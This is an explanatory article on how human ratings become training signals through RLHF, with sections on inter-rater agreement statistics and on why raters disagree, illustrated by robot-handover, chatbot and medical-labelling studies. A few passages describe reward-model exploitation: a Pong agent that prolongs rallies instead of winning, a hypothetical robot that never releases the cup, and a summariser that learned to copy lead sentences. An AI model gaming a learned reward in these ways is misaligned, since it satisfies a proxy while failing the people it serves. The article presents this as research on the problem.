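# Human ratings as training signals for autonomous systems: reliability, disagreement and accountability

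## How does a human judgement become a training signal?

An autonomous system is software or a machine that chooses actions without a person approving each one, such as a household robot, a driverless car or an AI agent that works through tasks on a computer. Many of these systems learn part of their behaviour from people called raters (also annotators or labellers), who judge what the systems did. These judgements serve as a training signal, which is information that makes a learning system more likely to repeat one behaviour and less likely to repeat another. The best-known method for turning judgements into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed much of it on simulated robots and video games during the 2010s, and developers have used it on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude since 2022, as Lodoen and Orchard recount in *Ethics and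 Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

In a hypothetical case, a household robot hands someone a cup while three people judge its motion. *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016) is an early example of similar research.

### Goals that are easier to judge than to write down

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot's designers write a reward function, a formula that converts sensor readings into a number, higher for better behaviour. The robot then uses trial and error to find a policy (the rule for choosing its next action, usually a neural network) that collects as much reward as possible.

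Such a formula can require that the cup stay upright and end up within reach, but it is harder to specify how close the arm may come and how fast. *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study in which a robot handed a mug to twelve people, cites earlier findings that the distance a person finds comfortable changes with how smooth the motion is and how menacing it feels. A designer therefore cannot settle distance first and smoothness afterwards. A crude formula such as "finish quickly, with the cup near the hand" could give full marks to an arm that lunges at someone's chest.

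*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that brought RLHF to large neural networks, makes this argument using the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A simple stand-in for the goal often produces behaviour that satisfies the stand-in but not the person. Yet any of our three people can see within a second or two that a lunge was bad, and RLHF relies on that ability.

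People could also show the robot what to do. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, trained their system on 1,000 recorded handovers between humans and then added preference learning. But as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, a person cannot easily demonstrate the right motion for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one, though they can judge the motion without that skill.

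### The RLHF loop

Why not let a person hand out the reward directly, moment by moment? Because the robot may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it. RLHF gets round this with a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict the raters' judgements as a number and then stands in for them. In the 2017 experiments people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. For the cup, the loop runs like this:

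1. The robot attempts the handover many times, clumsily at first, and the software records the attempts.
2. The software shows raters pairs of short clips. A rater picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare the two. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors needed three to five seconds for the average answer. A tie counted half for each clip, and pairs that a rater could not compare dropped out of the data.
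3. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as it can manage.
4. The robot practises against the reward model, with no person watching, and its policy shifts towards motions that score highly.
5. The new policy produces new motions, raters compare some of those, and the cycle continues.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had a formula for, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. On simulated robotics tasks with a known reward, the system performed nearly as well with about 700 comparisons per task as it did with the true reward. Results on Atari games were weaker. In Qbert, the system that learned from human raters never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to understand.

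Step 5 matters because the policy can move into behaviour that the early clips did not cover. This sometimes happened in Pong when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward model learned only part of the goal, so the system avoided losing points but did not try to win any, and rallies went on and on. A cup robot could go wrong in the same way. If the early clips mostly show dropped cups, the reward model may learn little beyond "do not drop it", and a robot that never lets go of the cup will score very well.

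Chatbot training adds a stage before this loop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence, in which developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people, then fit a reward model to comparisons between the model's own answers, and finally optimise the policy against that reward model. In this last stage, the policy maximises the predicted reward minus a constant, τ, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. Without some such penalty, the policy tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates, such as repetitive or very wordy ones.

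### The Bradley–Terry model

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of RLHF takes it from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A and B are two motions, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them. In the 2017 system, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. P is the probability that a rater picks A, and exp is the exponential function.

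Suppose A is a slow handover with a score of 2 and B is a brisk one with a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The predicted probability that a rater chooses the slow handover is therefore about 73%. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimated probability that one will beat the other.

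Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If two of our three people pick the slow handover and one picks the brisk one, the best fit is P = 2/3, which means r(A) − r(B) is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With thousands of pairs, the network cannot set each difference separately. It has to learn features of the motion that account for the choices overall, and it can use those features to score motions that nobody has rated.

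The formula uses a single reward function, r, for all raters, so it treats any disagreement between them as chance. Under this assumption, the person who picked the brisk handover also values the slow one more, and happened to give the answer that raters give one time in three. But perhaps this person uses a wheelchair, the slow arc passes close to their face, and they would pick the brisk motion every time. The data would show two votes to one in either case.

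Liu and colleagues use the term "homogeneous feedback" for the assumption that all raters judge alike. They note that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the learned reward. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers report no agreement statistics in their methods sections, which suggests that developers seldom check the assumption.

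Christiano and colleagues loosened the formula in one respect by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. With that allowance, the 0.73 above becomes about 0.71, and the prediction can't exceed 0.95, however large the difference in score. The allowance is the same for every rater, and all raters still share one r.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method, uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy directly from the recorded choices, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Training changes each answer's log-probability from its value under the starting model. DPO needs no reward model because, for the best policy under the drift penalty, the difference between these changes for two answers to the same prompt, multiplied by a constant,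 equals their reward difference, r(A) − r(B). Because it uses the same formula, DPO also assumes a single shared reward.

### Scores, comparisons, corrections and bodily responses

A choice between two clips is only one of the things a rater can give.

| Kind of feedback | With the cup | What the training data hold |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Six out of ten" for one handover | One motion and a number on a fixed scale |
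| Comparison | "The second was better" | Two motions and the winner |
| Correction | The person pushes the arm lower as it moves | The robot's motion and the altered one |
| Bodily response | The person flinches | A sensor recording tied to a moment in the motion |

The entries for scores, comparisons and corrections follow the formal definitions in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). Bodily responses differ because the person need not intend them as feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "reactions" for implicit feedback on behaviour that a person has just observed. Laboratories may record these responses with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Another model, called a decoder, then has to estimate the person's judgement from the recording.

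Scores seem the most informative because they record how good a motion was, but the rater has to keep the scale steady, and one person's six may be another's eight. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they report this as an observation and did not measure it. They tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or scores, using simulated raters that knew the true reward. Comparisons worked clearly better on the robotics tasks, and neither was consistently better on Atari. This result concerns how well the algorithm copes with widely varying numbers and is not evidence about people.

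Unlike a score or a comparison, a correction indicates how a motion should change, such as lower or slower. However, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible reward functions further than corrections or demonstrations can. A comparison can involve any two motions, while a correction only compares a motion with an altered version that has the same starting point. The proof assumes that every answer is correct and allows comparisons across all possible motions, so it describes a best case rather than what a few people would achieve in a short session.

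Raters of chatbots can also write out their criticism. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of a written critique they preserve. They range from methods that train the model on the full text to preference methods, which reduce a comment such as "too fast near my face" to a single number.

### What people still rate in 2026

Much of the reward no longer comes from people, because developers let programs check results where they can, for example by matching answers or running tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, since a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is hard to game as long as the check matches the goal. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the vast majority of training for AI agents now relies on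 test suites. A sensor could likewise confirm that the cup changed hands without a spill, but not that the person felt at ease. Liu and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that automatic checks capture a narrow kind of quality and that subjective or context-dependent tasks still need human feedback.

AI judges now do some of that subjective grading too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a set-up in which each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted sum of the marks becomes the reward. Human judgement can still shape the criteria and weights, but no person needs to look at the individual answer.

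Only people can settle whether such a judge agrees with them. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at Meta removed sections from published computer-science papers and had language models write replacements. AI judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, and an AI judge with a standard grading rubric scored the replacement higher every time. To correct this, Meta built graders that favour the expert text. The human evidence that this worked consists of 38 judgements, 18 of them from authors rating sections of their own papers, which is thin support for one researcher's claim to have "solved" the problem.

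Developers still use human raters on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models says that crowd workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which they try to provoke bad behaviour. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. *The Verification Horizon* uses written feedback extracted from people's ordinary exchanges with an agent as training data, because test suites limit training to tasks that a program can grade.

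We cannot tell from these worker numbers how much of the reward comes from people, or how much of that reflects their own judgement. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document, seen by Cox, that lists more than ten thousand contractors on some OpenAI projects, and reports that employers have dismissed several contractors for letting AI do the work. Another contractor, who had rated models for various companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. An allowance for random error like the one from 2017 can absorb some of the random choices, but it does not cover deliberately reversed rankings. Ratings that a contractor secretly takes from a chatbot also enter the data as human preferences.

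## How is agreement between raters measured, and how much is there?

A contractor who picks answers at random will often contradict colleagues who judged the same items. Developers can detect this only if they give some items to several people and measure inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters judge the same item the same way. Several statistics measure it, and they can give very different values for the same ratings.

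### Four statistics

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews more than a dozen measures of agreement. Four of them cover most of the data in RLHF and medical imaging.

| Statistic | Data it suits | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Categories, such as safe or unsafe | Two at a time |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories; a weighted version handles ordered grades | Two |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered grades or numerical scores, even with some ratings missing | Two or more |
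| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numerical scores | Two or more |

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It doesn't account for chance, so two people who flipped coins to choose between two clips would still agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For ordered grades, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Its quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Fleiss' kappa extends the basic idea to three or more raters.

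Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to count disagreement. Any mismatch between categories usually counts as 1, while a mismatch between numerical scores can count as the squared difference. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, which makes it suitable for large projects where nobody rates every item.

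The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has several versions, which can give different results for the same scores. Suppose one person scores three cup handovers 4, 5 and 6 out of ten, and another scores them 6, 7 and 8. Both rank the handovers in the same order, but the second person's scores are always two points higher. The consistency version of the ICC ignores this constant gap and gives 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts it and gives 0.33. Other versions describe the reliability of a panel's average score instead of one person's score.

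### Why rare unsafe actions lower kappa

Two raters label 100 of a household robot's actions as safe or unsafe:

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 actions, so percentage agreement is 85%. If each rater kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random, both would be expected to say "safe" for 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.56%, of the actions and "unsafe" for 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.56%. Chance agreement is therefore about 78%, and kappa is (0.8500 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. Krippendorff's alpha, which pools the two raters' labels to estimate chance agreement, is about 0.32.

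Chance agreement is so high because both raters call nearly everything safe. If about half the actions were unsafe instead, the raters might agree that 43 were safe and 42 were unsafe, and still disagree on 15. Percentage agreement would again be 85%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.70.

In an extreme case from *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters agreed on 90.4% of the pairs they checked. Each had approved 95% of the pairs, so they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa was −0.011. The researchers therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when one label dominates, and found it was 0.894. Alpha can have the same problem as kappa. In one part of *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand relationships between people, three raters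 gave identical labels 86.2% of the time, yet alpha was 0.643.

For the robot, AC1 would be about 0.81, which looks far more reassuring than the kappa of 0.31. But of the 20 actions that at least one rater called unsafe, both raters called only 5 unsafe. A developer who wants the robot to avoid unsafe actions needs the raters to agree on which actions are unsafe, so the low kappa is a good reason for concern here.

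Kappa can still be high when one category is rare. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, three oral and maxillofacial specialists sorted photographs of people's mouths. All three agreed on 97.5% of them, and about 91% of those photographs showed no visible lesion. Fleiss' kappa was 0.921, which is possible only because the specialists also agreed about most of the lesions.

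### Agreement in preference data

As the previous section noted, most major RLHF papers report no agreement statistics in their methods sections, but several early papers did give percentages. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four texts, so random choices would match 25% of the time. Pairs of raters agreed 38% of the time when choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, and 46% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters chose between two summaries, again mostly of Reddit posts, and agreed 72% of the time. Chance is 50% with two options, so the raw figures are not comparable. One way to compare them is to calculate how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement each covers, which is 28% for the 2019 summaries and 44% for the 2020 ones. The 2020 team trained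 its raters, discussed disagreements with them and dismissed the weakest.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports that the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group agreed 77.3% of the time, although its members had not passed the first group's screening test.

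Agreement was lower at Anthropic, where researchers and crowd workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic had picked workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the AI and did not filter them on agreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new raters judged preference data of this kind. Their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time, and the alpha among the new raters was 0.25.

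Agreement rates partly depend on what developers ask. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 66.5% about which was safer, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Developers can also teach raters to agree. During the two months of labelling for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers had replaced criteria they considered too simple and discussed workers' questions almost daily. This rise shows that the workers learned the researchers' definition of harm, which other people may not share.

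Percentages from early papers often rest on a small shared sample, because most items had a single rater. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual votes behind two larger datasets:

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Four raters per pair chose the better answer, or a tie, and marked whether it was slightly or significantly better. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268.
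- HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker Nvidia, has about 12,000 pairs in this unfiltered form. Three to five raters per pair scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues used the difference between the two scores as the preference. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.389.

Raters favoured different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs where every rater saw a tie or had only a slight preference.

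Nvidia's own figures for HelpSteer2 are much higher. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, engaged about 1,000 raters. Quadratic-weighted kappa for the helpfulness scores began at 0.465, rose to 0.706 and ended at 0.791. Some of that rise came from clearer guidelines and repeated checks, but the team also discarded about half of all the annotations. It kept only the three closest of five ratings for each answer, which raises agreement even if nobody rates more carefully. It also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped pairs where the remaining scores were more than two points apart.

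The companion dataset shows the effect of selection more directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 once the team kept the three closest votes for each pair and removed pairs where even those were far apart. For example, if the votes were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which still span four points, so the team would remove the pair. Kappa reached 0.878 after the team also removed pairs whose average rounded to zero. The 0.489 is a better guide to how far people agree about chatbot answers, because the 0.878 covers only the pairs left after filtering.

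The evidence that this filtering helps is mixed. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test, against 66.1% for the same base model trained on Nvidia's earlier dataset, which had one rater per answer. But the two datasets differ in their prompts and answers, so agreement may explain only part of the gain. The 2020 summarisation team found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve its reward model, and that most attempts to filter the data made the model worse.

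Agreement on the work of AI agents is not obviously better. For *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing the AI judges that evaluate such agents, three people judged 150 pairs. They were unanimous on 77 (51%), where coin flips would give 25%. Alpha was 0.350. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.63, depending on which two raters were compared.

### Agreement among medical specialists

Raters disagree even about diagnoses, which should be easier to agree on than preferences because the patient either has the disease or does not. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies with kappas between 0.40 and 0.65 for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

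In their own study, three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs on a five-point scale, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Quadratic-weighted kappa between each specialist's first grades and the consensus was 0.82 to 0.91. For three ophthalmologists who did not take part in the discussion, it was 0.80 to 0.84. These figures measure each grader's agreement with a consensus that the specialists had helped to form, not agreement between two individual graders.

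Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, compared two ophthalmologists' grades to create a reference for testing an AI system. The two gave the same grade to 92.8% of images, but kappa was only 0.52. When the researchers reduced the grades to "disease" or "no disease", agreement was 94.8% and kappa 0.64. Only 19 of the 336 images in the main analysis showed disease, so the gap between agreement and kappa has the same cause as it did for the robot's unsafe actions.

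Six doctors assessing ultrasound images of ovarian tumours reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.612, according to *Ultrasound-based deep learning model as an assistant improves the diagnosis*. Kappa was 0.377 for benign tumours alone and 0.410 for malignant tumours alone. The overall figure can exceed both because each group contains mostly one correct answer, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

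Developers still need one label per image to train on, and they treat it as the correct answer, or ground truth. *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage* describes a typical solution, a majority vote. A surgery resident, a senior surgeon and a medical graduate student sorted 1,018 images into three classes according to whether the patient was ready for a bowel examination. All three agreed on 47.2% of the images, and a two-to-one vote settled another 52.7%. More than half of the labels the model learned from therefore had a dissenter, and a label alone does not show whether anyone disagreed with it.

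### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary, and did not derive them from any test of how good ratings must be for a particular use, such as training a reward model.

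Later writers changed the boundaries, so similar figures can now have different labels. The ovarian study calls its 0.612 "substantial", while Krogh and colleagues call their 0.64 "moderate". The choice of statistic matters even more. For the same 100 actions, the robot raters' kappa of 0.31 is "fair" on the original scale, but their AC1 of 0.81 would be "almost perfect". ICC users have other conventions and often regard values above 0.75 as strong.

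A single figure also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The ovarian study describes agreement on malignant tumours as "moderate" because kappa was 0.410, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.244 to 0.443, and most of that range is only "fair".

James cites researchers who consider fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks and would rather repeat the rating exercise to see what level of agreement is normal for it. This seems sensible for RLHF, because two people with different tastes in handovers may never reach an agreement of 0.6, however carefully they work. A developer who insists on 0.6 may end up excluding one of those tastes.

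### Reliability and validity

Agreement between raters is evidence that their ratings are reliable. Validity is a different property, which is whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to. Raters who share a bias can produce ratings that are reliable but not valid.

In the 2019 summarisation experiment, raters strongly preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source over summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that many raters had checked mainly for copying, which is quick to do. On the Reddit task, raters agreed with one another 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time, while two researchers agreed 61% of the time. The margins of error are fairly wide, but the pattern is consistent with a habit that the raters shared and the researchers did not. The system learned to copy too. After training, 77.6% of its summaries of news articles began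 with the article's first three words, compared with 5.1% of the human-written ones.

A majority of experts can also be wrong. Krause and colleagues found that a majority vote of the three retina specialists missed 11.9% of the moderate or worse cases that the same specialists identified after discussion.

In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues, 2026), two ophthalmologists graded 30 single photographs of premature babies' retinas and agreed on 26. Eighteen of the photographs came from babies with plus disease, a sign that helps doctors decide whether to treat. One ophthalmologist called 14 of these 18 photographs healthy, and the other called 17 healthy. They may well have described the photographs correctly, because the diagnosis came from a full set of images and a single image may not show the disease.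 But their answers would be badly wrong as labels for the babies' condition, and asking more ophthalmologists to grade the same photographs would probably not fix them.

Scores can still have a usable average when agreement is low. Suppose each person's score for a handover is the true value plus a bias that everyone shares plus an individual random error. If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the random error in the average of n scores has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If σ is 2 points, averaging nine people's scores reduces it to about 0.67 points. Averaging more scores does not reduce the shared bias.

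The Spearman–Brown formula expresses the same idea in terms of reliability. If one person's scores have an ICC of r, the average of k people's scores has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.5 and three raters, this gives 0.75. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) used such averages in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where 46 contractors graded how well documents answered search queries. Each document's label was the mean grade from at least three people. A second, independent panel's grades tracked these averages fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.773.

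Majority votes can also become more reliable with more raters. In the 2020 summarisation project, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If each rater were right 72% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 81% of the time. The smaller gain could be due to shared errors or to inconsistency among the researchers, who agreed with each other only 73% of the time on a subset of the comparisons. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, because it wanted as many comparisons as possible.

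All these calculations assume that there is one right answer and that raters miss it at random. They do not apply to the wheelchair user's rating in the handover example, because that user has a good reason to prefer the brisk motion.

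## Why do raters disagree with one another?

A rater who glanced away and missed a spill would change their answer after one replay, but the wheelchair user from the handover example would still prefer the brisk motion after ten. Either disagreement can lower kappa by the same amount, so a developer can't tell from kappa whether to retrain a rater, rewrite the instructions or accept that people want different things.

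### Four causes

Most explanations for disagreement involve mistakes, unclear tasks, different interpretations of a criterion, or different values and professional approaches. The chatbot answers that Zhang and colleagues examined include examples of all four.

One pair of answers responds to a user who wants an algorithm for finding a generator, a number whose powers produce every member of a certain group of integers. One answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who knows little number theory could choose that answer by mistake.

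Another user types "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one answer, the model introduces itself as robust and scalable, while the other answer shows the prompt where a real server would wait for a command. The task is unclear, and raters cannot ask which answer the user wanted.

Raters who understand the task can still interpret a criterion differently. For example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, and gets one answer of 356 words and another of 53. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean thorough will probably pick the long answer, while one who takes it to mean quick to use will pick the short one.

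Careful raters may disagree because their values differ. For example, a user might ask for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and raters might compare an answer that rejects physical discipline with one that lists methods. Two raters may choose differently because they disagree about how people should treat animals.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a similar division and match each cause to a remedy. Mistakes call for training and quality control, ambiguous rules need rewriting, and differences in values require a decision about whose view the system should follow. They add that ambiguous rules and differences in values are hard to separate. If a rule tells a chatbot to encourage freedom and equality, whoever clarifies it must choose one idea of freedom over another.

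### Ten categories of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues began with the pairs on which raters diverged, 39% of those in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, they counted a one-point difference between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

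They studied 100 of the diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories, in four classes:

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
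| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One pair can have several causes, so the shares in a class can add up to more than the class total, as with the four style categories in HelpSteer2, which sum to 108%. We can still tell that style played a part in at least 38% of the MultiPref disagreements (the share for the length category) and at most 82% (the sum of the style shares, if no pair had two style causes). For refusals, the range is 20% to 45% in MultiPref but only 4% to 8% in HelpSteer2. Task and errors have one category each, so the table gives their totals directly.

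Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. Their method cannot fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. When three of them independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58. A bigger problem is that none of the ten categories covers careless rating. The "errors" category refers to faults in the chatbot's answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently. If someone clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short answer, the resulting disagreement could easily be classed under "length". The taxonomy is good evidence that the answers differed in ways that could divide sensible people, but it does not show how often those differences determined the raters' choices.

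### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Kiana Jafari and colleagues tested whether professional training removes some of these differences. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The messages ranged from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts, and varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the problem.

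The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then independently scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater and Krippendorff's alpha.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
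| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

All eight ICCs are well below 0.40, the study's cutoff for poor reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICC to between 0.223 and 0.556, depending on the factor.

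Jafari and colleagues report that raters disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, although their figure for hallucinations was marginally higher. Scores lay 0.602 points from their average for replies about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is small, at about 0.14 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). But the strongest disagreements did tend to occur where a bad reply could do the most damage, since seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

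Interviews after the rating revealed three clinical approaches. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to replies that avoided harm even if they did little else. Expert B wanted replies that would lead a person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Expert C stressed that advice suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has almost no information about the user's circumstances.

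The experts disagreed most about boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Expert C explained that to score high, a reply had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not present itself as therapy.

### Could the psychiatrists have agreed?

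Jafari and colleagues argue that better calibration could not resolve this disagreement, because more discussion might only teach the psychiatrists to conform and there is no test that could prove one of them right. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious. They call for replication with other experts and allow that further calibration might help.

The caution is warranted, partly because the boundaries factor combined two criteria: whether the reply made the AI's limits clear, and whether it recommended professional help when needed. A reply with a good referral but no disclaimer partly fits the description of a 2 ("No disclaimer") and partly that of a 4, which includes recommending professional care. Experts C and A split almost exactly this way. Separate scores for the disclaimer and the referral might have removed much of the gap. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about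 whether a chatbot must always state that it is an AI, but a developer could then settle that question openly as policy.

A fixed gap between two raters' standards is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither rater's scores depended on the replies. The alpha of −0.203 therefore does not mean that Expert C disliked the replies that Expert A liked.

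The paper also misinterprets Expert C's harm scores. A 5 on this scale means no foreseeable harm, so Expert C, whose averages were the highest at 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, saw the least harm, not the most as the paper says. This weakens the account of a psychiatrist who was consistently strict because of a single clinical philosophy.

The replies themselves also partly explain the low ICCs. All three psychiatrists gave average severity scores of 3.94 or more, so they found most replies fairly harmless. When replies differ little in quality, even modest disagreement between raters makes up most of the variation, and the ICC falls. This resembles the problem of rare unsafe actions described in the previous section.

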